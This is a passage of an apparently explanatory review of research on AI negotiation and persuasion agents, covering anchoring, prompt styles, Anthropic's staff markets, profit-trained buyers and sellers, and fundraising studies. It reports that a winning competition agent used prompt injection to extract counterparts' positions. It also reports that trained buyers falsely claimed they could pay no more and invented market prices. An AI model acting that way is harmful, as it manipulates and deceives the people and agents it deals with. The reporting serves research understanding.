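QwQ resisted anchoring with or without the warning, and lost nothing when warned. Comparing QwQ with Qwen2.5 is cleaner than comparing o1 with GPT-4o, because Alibaba developed QwQ from Qwen2.5. Reasoning does not always protect a buyer, however, since o1 did better than GPT-4o only when it was warned.

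When warned buyers faced the same opening price, o1 paid less than GPT-4o in 35 of 50 cases. In one case, the seller asked $2,850 for the apartment, and o1 got it for $1,950 while GPT-4o paid $2,400. But o1 also paid less when the seller had no anchoring instruction, so its lower prices are only partly due to resisting the anchor.

Personality made no measurable difference to how much buyers lost from anchoring. Takenami and colleagues gave every agent a random profile on the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits, by adding trait adjectives with modifiers such as "very" or "a bit" to its instructions. The correlations between the buyer's traits and this loss ran from −0.09 to 0.10, and none was significant. Agreeableness, which might be expected to make buyers give in more, had correlations within 0.06 of zero.

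### Tough agents and warm agents

Most people who send an agent to negotiate will probably tell it to be tough or nice rather than specify its first move. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote prompts of this broader kind for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, and each negotiated against every other. The results below come from the 2025 analysis, which covers about 120,000 negotiations. The later version in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* covers more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*.

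In the final round, agents negotiated a lease, a job offer and the price of a chair. The lease and the job offer involved several issues, so both sides could gain by giving way on what mattered less to them. The agents knew they could walk away.

Vaccaro and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.5, rate from 0 to 100 how much each prompt emphasised warmth (friendliness, sympathy and an interest in the other side's needs) and dominance (assertiveness, competitive tactics and a focus on self-interest). A prompt could score high on both. One of the researchers independently rated some of the prompts as a check. The scores describe what entrants asked their agents to do, which may differ from what the agents did.

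Warm agents reached more deals, both over the chair and in the negotiations with several issues, but earned fewer points per completed deal. In the negotiations with several issues, their extra deals more than made up for this, so they earned more points overall. Dominant agents earned more points per completed deal but created less value for the two sides together, and dominance was not significantly related to how often they reached a deal.

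Reaching extra deals matters more when negotiations often fail. Failure must have been common in the competition, because the agent with the best combined performance reached agreement in only 81% of its negotiations, and that was among the highest rates. Warmth would help less in a setting like the supply-chain contests between different companies' models, where every negotiation ended in a deal.

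MIT Sloan says aggressive agents are more likely to end in an impasse. This seems to conflict with the finding that dominance had no significant effect on agreement. A likely explanation is that "aggressive" in everyday speech covers coldness as well as dominance, and the agents that lost deals in the 2025 analysis were the cold ones. If so, an agent could press hard for a price without losing many more deals, provided it stayed friendly.

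Vaccaro and colleagues did not measure opening offers, so these results can't isolate their effect. They mention that dominance can establish favourable anchors in negotiations between people, but their transcript analysis counted features of language such as thanks, hedging and direct questions. Dominant agents hedged less and asked more direct questions. They may have got better terms by opening high, conceding slowly or finding out more about the other side.

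The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection to make its counterparts reveal their positions. Prompt injection is slipping commands into a message so that the model reading it obeys them. Whenever a counterpart then proposed something worse than the position it had revealed, the agent asked, "how am I supposed to do that?" An agent that already knows the other side's limit has little use for an anchor. Counterparts of the prompt-injecting agent rated the experience among the worst 4% in the competition. These ratings come from models, but they have some bearing on people, since Vaccaro and colleagues found a correlation of 0.54 between human and agent ratings.

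The entrants wrote their own prompts, so warmth was not assigned at random. Someone who thinks to make an agent friendly may also be better at telling it how to prepare. The number of negotiations can also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the findings about warmth and dominance rest on the prompts of 253 people.

### Markets with real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had agents trade people's own belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. Each employee had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in Slack, a workplace messaging system, without checking with anyone. They made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods.

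Some participants wanted a gentle agent, including one who didn't want his colleagues to think of him as a haggler. But another participant, a buyer, told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", meaning it should open with an extremely low offer.

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, though only one run led to real exchanges. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. To study the instructions, Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify the participants who had asked for aggressive bargaining.

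| Outcome | Opus instead of Haiku | Aggressive instructions instead of others |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an item sells | +6.6 points (p = 0.057) | +5.2 points (p = 0.43) |
| Price when selling | +$2.68 (p = 0.030) | +$0.95 (p = 0.275) |
| Price when buying | −$2.45 (p = 0.015) | +$0.56 (p = 0.778) |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. By that standard, the model affected prices but the instructions did not. The median item sold for $12, so a difference of two or three dollars was substantial.

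Aggressive sellers' items sold for about $6 more than other people's. But these sellers had named higher asking prices in their interviews, by about $26 on average, and the difference fell to $0.95 once Anthropic took that into account. Anthropic concludes that aggressive instructions didn't help.

A seller's asking price is usually where the haggling starts, so adjusting for it can hide the effect of a high opening offer. Aggressive sellers may have earned the extra $6 because they asked for more, or because they owned more valuable things, which would have nothing to do with tactics. The comparison can't separate these explanations, but it does suggest that an aggressive manner added little beyond the starting price.

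Buyers provide a better test because they had no asking price to adjust for. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more than others, but this estimate is imprecise. A rough calculation from its p-value gives a 95% confidence interval from about $3 less to about $4 more. Project Deal therefore found no benefit from telling a buyer to bargain hard, but it could have missed one as large as the $2.45 advantage that Opus had over Haiku as a buyer.

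The evidence on models is stronger because they were assigned to participants at random. Participants with Opus completed about two more deals on average than those with Haiku. Among the 44 items that sold in both mixed markets, once through each model, Opus got $3.64 more. Participants barely noticed the difference. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance.

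In one of these sales, the better model also opened higher. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and Haiku asked $40 for the same stone. Opus's price rose to $65 because several buyers wanted the ruby, while the other buyer talked Haiku down to $35. Competition between buyers, rather than anchoring, explains at least the last $5 of Opus's price. In another sale, between two Opus agents, the seller of a broken folding bicycle suggested about $75, the buyer offered $55, and they split the difference at $65.

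Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel, addressed the problem of self-chosen instructions. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away, chatted briefly with Claude about their tastes, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would like. Anthropic then re-ran every market dozens of times with different models and instructions. Once again, the model affected an agent's results more than the instructions did.

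Agents told to be tough and ruthless had a slight advantage, according to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese news article based on *Financial Times* reporting. Some of the more cooperative agents deliberately accepted books that their own principals ranked lower, so that every participant would get one.

The tough agents' advantage may have come from these concessions. If so, the advantage would shrink as more people gave their agents the same instruction. Gemini-3-Pro's advantage as a buyer in the supply-chain experiment also shrank when it faced a copy of itself.

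Project Swap is weaker evidence about opening offers than about toughness in general, because an agent succeeded by getting a book its principal ranked highly, not by getting a low price. The agents also had limited knowledge of which books were worth bargaining hard for. After the chat, an agent's ranking of the books agreed with its principal's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic attributes most of the market's shortcomings to this missing information rather than to poor trading.

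### Why the same advice works in one setting and not another

An instruction can only help if it changes what the agent does. The sellers in the Craigslist simulations were given a specific instruction about their first offer, and at least in the apartment example, the seller would otherwise have opened at its target. "Negotiate hard" is much vaguer, and it may be redundant because some models open ambitiously or haggle firmly without being told to. The agent that answered $75 with $55 for the bicycle may be an example, since its owner's best-known instruction was only about how it should talk, like "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck".

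Anthropic cites the agent that played a cowboy as evidence that its agents followed instructions well, since Claude kept up the act throughout. This is only partly reassuring, because an agent might put on an accent more readily than make a very low offer, which could lose the deal. Comparing first offers from buyers told to bargain hard with those from other buyers would show whether the agents lowballed.

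The counterparts differed across the studies even more than the instructions did. Buyers in the Craigslist simulations had no maximum price and nobody else to buy from, so they put up little resistance to high prices. In Project Deal, the agents knew what their principals were willing to pay and could choose among more than 500 listings. A seller there could ignore a lowball offer and wait for another buyer. The agents in the MIT competition had no rival offers, but they could leave the negotiation, and many did.

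The effect of the low stakes in the staff markets is harder to determine. Colleagues trading ping-pong balls and paperbacks have little reason to bargain hard with each other, and Anthropic says it did not make Project Deal especially competitive. This could have made aggressive agents milder, but it could also have made their counterparts more willing to concede, which should have helped any agent that did bargain hard. The low stakes are therefore a poor explanation of why aggression failed, though they are still a reason not to apply the result to commercial negotiations.

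Sample size and design explain part of the contrast. Takenami and colleagues compared the same items with and without the instruction, 322 times per condition, which makes a real difference easy to detect. Project Deal had only 69 participants, and the aggressive ones were different people with different belongings, so its failure to find an effect is only weak evidence that there is none. Anthropic notes a tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that how people prompt their agents affects how well the agents perform. NegotiationArena also found that a model could win substantially more often by acting aggressively or pretending to be desperate.

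The age of the models also matters. The Craigslist simulations and the MIT competition mostly used models from 2024, and companies have since released far more capable ones. If current buyers resist anchors as QwQ did, sellers told to open high will gain less from them than they did from GPT-4o. The results for o1 suggest that this resistance may depend on whether the buyer has been told to expect the tactic.

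## How training for profit produces extreme openings

An agent trained for profit may learn to open high without being told to, since its developer chooses only what to reward. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and a program scores each attempt. Training then makes whatever the model did in its high-scoring attempts more likely.

### A buyer rewarded for low prices

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen3-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, to act as a buyer, using 802 products with Amazon price records. A fixed copy of the same model played the seller. The buyer spoke first and could send at most six messages. Each side knew only its own price limit, and the software blocked any seller reply that went below the seller's cost.

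A completed deal earned the buyer this reward:

R = (B − P) / |B − C|

Here B is the buyer's budget, P is the price and C is the seller's cost. When a deal was possible, the reward for making one was the buyer's share of the surplus. The buyer received a reward of 0 if there was no deal. If it offered more than its budget or broke the required format, the negotiation ended with a reward of −1. For some products the seller's cost was above the budget, so the best the buyer could do was walk away with 0.

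This formula accounts for impasses, but not for opening offers or anything that happens after the sale, such as a seller refusing to deal with the same buyer again.

The instructions also favoured hard bargaining. They included the goal of getting a price "as low as possible" and an example reply in which a buyer who is "tight on budget" offers $10 for a $15 apple. The untrained model opened close to its budget under the same instructions, so they can't explain the change on their own. They may have made low openings easier for the model to discover during training.

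### Four phases of training

The training ran for 60 iterations. In each one, the buyer negotiated eight times over each of 64 products, and the training reinforced the attempts that scored above average for their product.

In the first 12 iterations, the opening ratio fell from near 1, as lower openings brought lower prices and therefore more reward. Between iterations 12 and 20, the buyer opened so low that sellers often refused to agree. Negotiations took longer, the deal rate hit its lowest point, and the reward stalled because a few excellent deals could not make up for the failed negotiations, which earned zero. Between iterations 20 and 30, the buyer raised its openings slightly and the deal rate recovered. From iteration 30 to 60, the openings fell again, but the deal rate held at about 90%.

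The second fall in opening offers did not cause another collapse, so low openings alone did not drive sellers away, and the buyer must have changed something else in between. Liu and colleagues think it learned to persuade, using several turns of argument to keep the seller talking. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The buyer may only have learned how far to raise its offer, and when, before the turns ran out. A test that kept the buyer's prices but removed its arguments would help separate these explanations.

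The length of the negotiations is also inconclusive. Overall, negotiations got longer in the last phase, as one would expect from a buyer that talks sellers down slowly. But where a deal was possible, their length peaked around iteration 20 and then settled at a lower level.

### One bottle of cologne, before and after training

Liu and colleagues present two negotiations over the same bottle of cologne. Its list price was $70, the buyer's budget was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24.

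The untrained buyer opened at $50, an opening ratio of 0.89. The seller asked for $60. The buyer then offered $56, told the seller this was its maximum, and bought at that price, gaining none of the surplus.

The trained buyer opened at $10, an opening ratio of 0.18, and said it was "really tight on budget". This was an extreme opening in the strict sense, since the seller would have lost money by accepting it. The seller replied that it couldn't go below $30. The buyer offered $25, the seller asked for $35, and the buyer then offered $30 and said it could "go no higher", although its budget was $56. The seller accepted. The buyer's surplus share was (56 − 30) / (56 − 23.24), or 79%.

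Most of the difference came from the seller's first counteroffer, which was $60 after an opening of $50 but $30 after an opening of $10. Anchoring would predict a lower counteroffer after a lower opening. But there was only one negotiation of each kind, and the plea of poverty gave the seller another reason to go lower.

The buyer's later persuasion only undid the seller's attempt to go back up to $35. The buyer's final offer of $30 matched the minimum the seller had already named in its first reply.

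These transcripts also include the buyer's private reasoning, which the seller never saw. Before opening, the trained buyer wrote that it would start low "to test the seller's flexibility" and to drive the price down. This reasoning is better evidence of a deliberate tactic than the prices alone, although the buyer was instructed to think strategically before every message.

### Results against familiar and unfamiliar sellers

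Liu and colleagues then tested the buyer on 128 products not used in training, first against the seller it had trained against and then against OpenAI's GPT-5.4. For comparison, they also ran GPT-5.4 as a buyer, with its reasoning set to high.

| Buyer | Reward, practice seller | Deal rate, practice seller | Reward, GPT-5.4 seller | Deal rate, GPT-5.4 seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3-30B | 0.766 | 92.0% | 0.408 | 75.0% |
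| GPT-5.4 | 0.402 | 91.8% | 0.182 | 91.4% |
| Untrained Qwen3-30B | 0.013 | 73.4% | −0.274 | 60.5% |

Against the practice seller, the trained buyer closed as many deals as GPT-5.4 and took about 84% of the surplus in them, compared with GPT-5.4's 44%. The trained and untrained buyers had the same instructions and seller, so the training changed the buyer's behaviour.

The trained buyer failed to reach a deal in a quarter of its negotiations with the GPT-5.4 seller, but it still earned more than twice as much per negotiation as the GPT-5.4 buyer. Its average surplus share was 0.408 with failures included, so its share in completed deals must have been at least about 0.54. (The published table also gives 0.408 for completed deals, which can't be right.) Human negotiators make the same trade-off, getting better terms but fewer deals. The trained buyer suits a principal who can easily buy elsewhere,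 but someone who badly needs the item might prefer the GPT-5.4 buyer, which failed less than a tenth of the time.

The deal rate also fell when the practice seller received a new personality. It was 77% with a seller told to beg, 73% with one told to insult the buyer, and 40% with one told to refuse almost everything, though GPT-5.4 reached a deal only 7% of the time with the last one. The buyer's tactics therefore still made money with sellers it hadn't met, but its deal rate of about 90% seems to have depended on the seller it trained with.

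### SocialRL and the buyer that needed examples

The second study found a similar change in a much smaller model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, but only with help. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft describe SocialRL, the method they used to train the model on six tasks. Two of the tasks, Craigslist and Marketplace, are negotiations over a single price.

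In the Craigslist task, the buyer has a private target price and both sides can see the listing price. Hua and colleagues put every offer on a scale where 0 is the buyer's target and 1 is the listing price:

position = (offer − target) / (listing − target)

A negative position means the offer is below the target. For an item listed at $275 with a target of $209, the gap is $66, so an offer of $143, which is $66 below the target, has a position of −1. The table gives the buyer's average positions at three stages of training, with the equivalent price for that item in brackets.

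| Training | First offer | Second | Third | Fourth | First offers below target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.04 ($212) | +0.35 ($232) | +0.41 ($236) | +0.45 ($239) | 3% |
| Imitation | −1.21 ($129) | −0.30 ($189) | −0.08 ($204) | −0.06 ($205) | 71% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | −1.48 ($111) | −0.73 ($161) | −0.22 ($194) | +0.01 ($210) | 78% |

Imitation training, in which the model first learned to reproduce example negotiations, introduced the low openings. Reinforcement learning then pushed them lower and slowed the concessions that followed. By the fourth offer, the two trained buyers were at about the same price. The later columns include only negotiations that were still going, so the columns don't all cover the same cases.

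The reward in this task peaks at the target price, so a buyer with a target of $209 gets no more reward for paying $190 than for paying $209. Opening at $111 is therefore useful only because it leaves room to finish near the target. In one negotiation over this item, the untrained buyer opened at $209 and paid the full $275. The trained buyer offered $150 and then $165, turned down $250, and bought at $190.

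Imitation accounted for most of the change in the model's openings but less than a third of its total improvement in score. It moved the average opening from +0.04 to −1.21. The average score on the Craigslist task was 0.318 before training, 0.397 after imitation and 0.583 after reinforcement learning. The comparison is rough because each stage changed many things at once, but it suggests that a low opening helps a buyer little if it concedes right afterwards.

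Training also changed the buyer's language. The share of messages in which it revealed its target fell from 52.7% before training to 1.0% after imitation, while the share that referred to market prices rose from 3.7% to 29.6%. The buyer invented some of these references, because the simulation supplied no comparable prices. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of messages with phrases such as "final offer" and "firm limit" to 13.3%. It also brought the share of polite messages, which had dropped from 53% to 15% with imitation, back up to 51%. The trained buyer was polite but pressed hard on price, a combination that results from the MIT competition suggested could work.

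In the Marketplace task, the untrained buyer had an average opening ratio of 0.956, and 62% of its opening messages revealed its budget or its limit. After training, the ratio was 0.361 and its opening messages almost never revealed either. For a buyer with $600 to spend, the average opening offer would fall from $574 to $217. The average score rose from 0.174 to 0.838.

### Transfer between price negotiations

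Training the model on either price task improved its score on the other. Training on Craigslist raised the Marketplace score from 0.174 to 0.491, and training on Marketplace raised the Craigslist score from 0.318 to 0.502. Training on any of the other four tasks, which included dividing up camping supplies and scheduling meetings, raised neither score by more than 0.01.

Most of the transfer from Craigslist to Marketplace came from the examples, since the model scored 0.444 on Marketplace after imitation alone. Hua and colleagues report these transfer results as scores, not opening offers, so the model may have carried over the habit of keeping its budget secret as much as that of opening low. Either habit would help a buyer that used to announce its limit in its first message.

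### Why one model found low openings and the other did not

Hua and colleagues first tried reinforcement learning on Craigslist without examples, and it failed. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already tries, and the untrained model opened below its target 3% of the time. Liu's buyer also started with timid openings, but it learned to make extreme ones by trial and error.

The starting points may explain the difference. Liu's buyer opened near its budget, where any slightly lower offer saved money and earned a slightly higher reward, so it could lower its opening in small steps during training. The Craigslist buyer already opened at its target, which would have earned the full reward if the seller had accepted. It then raised its offer too fast. To do better, it probably had to both open lower and hold out longer, and a model is less likely to find two changes together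 by chance.

Other differences could matter just as much. Liu's model was more than seven times larger, and its instructions contained an example of a buyer asking for a low price. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

The Marketplace buyer could have helped test the explanation from starting points, because it started near its limit, as Liu's did. Hua and colleagues write that training began with imitation in both price tasks, but their table of transfer results lists imitation only for Craigslist. If the Marketplace buyer learned without examples, the explanation would look stronger.

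SocialRL also does not name the source of the Craigslist examples. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote the examples for a separate experiment on predicting what the other side will do, so it may have written these too. If so, the small model copied its low openings from a larger off-the-shelf model. In SocialRL, reinforcement learning strengthened a tactic that the examples had supplied, so Liu's study is better evidence that a reward for low prices can produce the tactic without demonstrations.

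### Sellers trained for profit

This kind of training also changes how sellers open. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 to sell under contracts with seven to ten terms, such as price and delivery. The reward was the contract's value to the seller, from 0 for its worst possible contract to 1 for its best, with a penalty of 0.3 for failing to agree. They tested the sellers on two buyers not used in training, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra.

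The seller always spoke first and was instructed to start conversationally. Before training, sellers rarely named terms in their first message. The table shows how this changed in the runs with the higher learning rates, in which each round of training altered the model more.

| Seller | First messages naming terms, before | After | Gain in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3B | 0.4% | 0.1% | +0.037 |
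| 2.3B, fastest learning rate | 0.4% | 94.2% | +0.050 |
| 4.5B | 4.4% | 20.7% | +0.089 |
| 12B | 2.4% | 76.6% | +0.076 |
| 31B | 26.0% | 99.7% | +0.080 |

The two largest sellers opened ambitiously and then made concessions. If the buyer had accepted their first terms, they would have scored 0.741 and 0.757 on average. Their final deals scored about 0.13 less. This doesn't show that the buyer could not have accepted the first terms.

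The sellers' gains in profit did not correspond to how often they opened with terms. The 4.5B seller gained the most, though it seldom opened with terms, and the smallest seller gained only a little more when it opened with them almost every time. Tabacof and Joglekar chose this measure after seeing the results, and they say a proper test would hold sellers to a fixed opening.

In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a seller that negotiates with several buyers in separate conversations and has too few messages to haggle with all of them. They rewarded the seller for its profit, and it learned to use price anchors and to probe for the buyer with the largest budget. All the buyers name a price before the seller says anything, so the seller's anchor is a reply to their opening offers.

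### A case where reinforcement learning softened the bargaining

A reward that includes profit doesn't always produce a tougher negotiator. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) trained 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models in two stages. The models first imitated negotiations that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had conducted with itself under instructions that recommended aggressive opening offers. They then went through reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1.

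Imitation roughly doubled the models' surplus share in most cases, and reinforcement learning then reversed the gain. As a buyer facing GPT-4.1, the 8B model took 22.4% of the surplus before training, 40.8% after imitation and 20.4% after reinforcement learning. The 14B seller's deal rate moved in the opposite direction, falling from 97.3% to 49.3% after imitation and then recovering to 99.0%.

Bergemann and colleagues argue that the reward used in training pushed the models to close deals on almost any terms. A model could earn up to 2.5 points, of which only 1 depended on its share of the surplus. The rest came from issuing valid commands and bargaining consistently. A model earned nothing for surplus whether it walked away or made a deal at a loss.

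This explanation fits the 14B seller, which had been losing half its deals, but it fits the 8B buyer badly. By their figures, that buyer reached a deal in 69.8% of feasible negotiations with GPT-4.1 both before and after reinforcement learning, while its share of the surplus halved. Liu's training also gave no reward for an impasse, yet Liu's buyer became tougher. One difference is that Liu's buyer lost a full point for going over its budget, but it isn't clear why this would make it bargain harder when a good deal was available. The cause of the softening remains uncertain.

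The same simulation also suggests that a good result depends on more than the opening. Five off-the-shelf models negotiated in it, with the same advice to open aggressively. As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at 3.04 times its cost on average, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It took 77.0% of the surplus and closed 95.6% of feasible deals, even though it conceded faster than any other seller. Gemini 2.5 Pro opened far more moderately and conceded slowly, yet it took almost as much of the surplus (72.6%) and closed 91.7% of feasible deals.

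### Commercial agents and human sellers

Companies already use software to haggle. Liu and colleagues, in their study of sellers with several buyers, mention Meta's tools for Facebook Marketplace, which help sellers handle enquiries and draft offers, and Walmart's system for negotiating with thousands of small suppliers. They describe these systems as mostly reactive and designed to keep conversations smooth. None of the five training studies examines how a commercial agent learned to bargain, so we can't tell from them whether any company has rewarded one for price in this way.

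Training an agent for profit would not be difficult. Liu's buyer needed about 31,000 simulated negotiations, and the 4.5B-parameter seller that Tabacof and Joglekar trained runs on a single 48-gigabyte graphics card. A company could produce extreme openings without intending to, by rewarding the agent only for price and leaving out whatever else the company cares about, such as whether suppliers come back.

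The bigger gap in the evidence is that every counterpart in these studies was a language model, and some conceded very readily. A human shopkeeper offered $10 for a $70 bottle of cologne might not reply with the lowest price they would take. The people in Petrowsky and colleagues' experiment moved towards extreme openings, but they also got angry and expected the talks to fail. Bergemann and colleagues say that tests with human counterparts are still needed.

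The closest evidence comes from agents that don't use language. Green and Plunkett (2022), cited by Bergemann and colleagues, trained buying agents on records of past eBay transactions. Those agents did better than human buyers by opening more aggressively and bargaining for longer. The records include human sellers' real responses to low offers, which a simulated seller may not reproduce. But an eBay buyer sends little more than a number, so we can't infer from this result how people would react to an agent that also says it can't afford more and calls its offer final.

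## What persuasion studies show about large first requests

Fundraisers who use the door-in-the-face technique open with a request they expect the donor to refuse, then ask for less. Language models can now raise more money in text chats than professional fundraisers, but there is little evidence that they use this technique. Where researchers have examined the first sum a model requests, the most noticeable pattern is that models ask for very little.

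### Lower opening prices without new instructions

In *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the format of a conversation changes how well a model pursues a goal. They tested two models, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-v4-Flash, on haggling and charity appeals. A chatbot normally replies to messages from a user. In their method, the model speaks through tool calls, the kind of command an agent uses to run a search or a program, and receives the other side's answers as tool results. The model also keeps its earlier private reasoning, which it would otherwise lose between turns. The method involves no training and adds no advice about tactics.

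In the price task, the model played a Craigslist buyer with a target price, and GPT-6-Luna played the seller. The method lowered opening offers by 3.74 percentage points of the list price and final prices by 1.95 points, compared with when the same models reasoned in an ordinary chat. On a bicycle listed at $500, the buyer would open about $19 lower and pay about $10 less.

On average, the final price fell by about half as much as the opening offer, as it would if the two sides split the difference without any anchoring. But the models differed. Qwen's opening offers fell by 5.62 points and its final prices by 2.35, while DeepSeek's opening offers fell by 1.85 points and its final prices by 1.56, more than splitting the difference alone can explain. The seller may have lowered its counteroffers, or the buyer may have held out longer. The method could have changed anything the buyer did, so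 the comparison can't show how much of the saving came from the opening offer.

These price figures also cover only the assignments that ended in a deal every time in both formats, 30 of 200 for Qwen and 101 for DeepSeek. The main results include failed negotiations and still favour the method. On a scale where 0 is halfway between the two sides' targets and 1 is the buyer's target, Qwen's average rose from 0.51 to 0.73 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.51. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell by only one or two percentage points. Keeping Qwen's earlier reasoning in an ordinary chat raised its score only to 0.57, so better memory doesn't explain most of the gain.

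In another scenario, the buyer wanted an item for about $14. With the new method, the two models opened below $14 in 10 of 30 runs. They then raised their offers or accepted a higher price, and all ten runs ended in a deal between $14.50 and $16. In ordinary chats with reasoning, only two runs opened that low, and both ended without a deal. This fits the training studies, in which a low opening helped only if the buyer also learned how to concede. However, the comparison relies on only two failures, and Chen and colleagues chose this scenario for close study because the method did well in it.

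In a third scenario, the researchers gave the model the goal of getting someone to come on a weekend trip, and the other person always declined. The model then got them to agree to a later trip 22 times in 30 with the new method and 12 times in 30 in ordinary chats with reasoning. The refusal and retreat resemble door-in-the-face more closely, but this was not door-in-the-face because the weekend trip was the model's actual goal and the later trip was only a fallback.

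### Why a tiny first request is the opposite tactic

In the donation task, a simulated person had earned $2 and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The model's instructions were to get as much as possible. The new method raised the average donation from $0.68 to $0.76 with Qwen and from $0.67 to $0.69 with DeepSeek.

Chen and colleagues then looked for first messages that mentioned a donation of less than $1. With 88 of the 200 simulated donors, Qwen mentioned such a sum at least once in ordinary chats with reasoning but never with the new method. The table compares these 88 donors with those to whom Qwen never mentioned such a sum in either format.

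| Model and donors | Number of donors | Average gift, ordinary chat | Average gift, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, tiny sum in ordinary chat only | 88 | $0.57 | $0.78 |
| Qwen, no tiny sum in either | 96 | $0.79 | $0.78 |
| DeepSeek, tiny sum in ordinary chat only | 49 | $0.53 | $0.69 |
| DeepSeek, no tiny sum in either | 146 | $0.71 | $0.70 |

The last column shows that both groups gave almost the same amount once the tiny sums were removed, which suggests that the models did not mention tiny sums mainly to less generous donors. This is still not a clean test, because Chen and colleagues sorted the donors afterwards and varied the format of the conversation, not the sum.

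Asking for a tiny sum first is the reverse of door-in-the-face, because the fundraiser expects the donor to agree and any second request is larger. If a larger request does follow, the tactic is foot-in-the-door. Otherwise, the donor may treat the tiny sum as the normal amount to give, which would be an anchoring effect that costs the charity money.

The rules of the task made small requests look especially bad. A conversation ended as soon as the donor settled on an amount, so a model that got a "yes" to 50 cents could not make the larger second request that foot-in-the-door depends on. Door-in-the-face was also hard to carry out, because the models averaged fewer than three turns per conversation. For each message, they had to pick a strategy from a list that included foot-in-the-door but not door-in-the-face, so we can't tell from the experiment how often they would choose a large first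 request on their own.

An older model, GPT-4.5, also asked for little. Windows Central's *Sam Altman on GPT-4.5* describes a test in which OpenAI had GPT-4.5 try to persuade another model, GPT-4o, to donate virtual money. GPT-4.5 took to making requests such as "Even just $2 or $3 from the $100 would help me immensely." It did better on the test than OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, but it raised less money than models that asked for more. Because a small request can persuade more donors but raise less money, studies need to measure a persuader's success rate separately from the amount it raises.

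### How a model beat professional fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that models can raise real money. The study compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Participants chatted by text with either Claude or a canvasser, without being told which, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. A control group chatted with a model about an unrelated topic.

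Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group, more than three times the canvassers' increase of 6.6 pence. It persuaded more people to give than the canvassers did, and got more from each person who gave. When the same people received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers any longer had a detectable influence on what they gave.

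Claude had instructions to use one strategy, giving concrete facts about what a donation achieves, which doesn't involve a large first request. It may have strayed from those instructions, but the published measures don't show whether it did. Participants rated their partner on seven persuasive mechanisms, but none of them covered following a refused request with a smaller one. The closest was commitment escalation, a relative of foot-in-the-door in which the persuader leads someone through increasingly firm commitments.

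Claude got higher ratings than the canvassers on all seven strategies. The largest gap, 15.0 points, was for helping people plan when and how to act. The second largest, 12.6 points, was for commitment escalation, and the gap for the strategy in Claude's instructions was 10.3 points. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people who feel persuaded may rate everything about the conversation more highly, so these ratings don't establish that Claude was secretly escalating commitments.

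The transcripts would be better evidence, because readers could count the large first requests in them. But only 24 examples from the project are public. The UK AI Security Institute's rules keep the others private, partly because they often contain personal data.

A simpler possible explanation for Claude's advantage is that it can write a lot very quickly. In the same project's experiments on political opinions, models averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for elite debaters. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models' lead over debaters who had practised against AI fell from 4.1 points to zero. The researchers did not test these limits in the donation experiment, so the explanation may not apply there.

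### Studies that label or compare tactics

Information may matter less for actions than for opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models try to persuade people to sign real petitions. Their second experiment, with 9,950 people, compared eight sets of instructions for the models. All eight raised the share of people who signed, from 16.2 percentage points for facts about the issue to 23.7 for a combination of all the other strategies. Commitment escalation raised it by 20.6 points, but none of the eight tested door-in-the-face.

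Emotional appeals, planning and pledges are very different ways to persuade someone, but their effects were similar in size. We can therefore infer very little about how a model persuaded someone from the fact that it got a signature or a donation.

Nozue, Nakano and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing door-in-the-face in *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies*. They gave a GPT-4o persuader a list of 31 strategies that included door-in-the-face, and let it choose one at each turn. A second persuader had only the ten strategies from PersuasionForGood, a collection of donation conversations. Another copy of GPT-4o played the donors. The persuader with 31 strategies succeeded in 83% of conversations, compared with 76% for the one with ten. With donors who began firmly against giving, the success rates were 47% and 34%.

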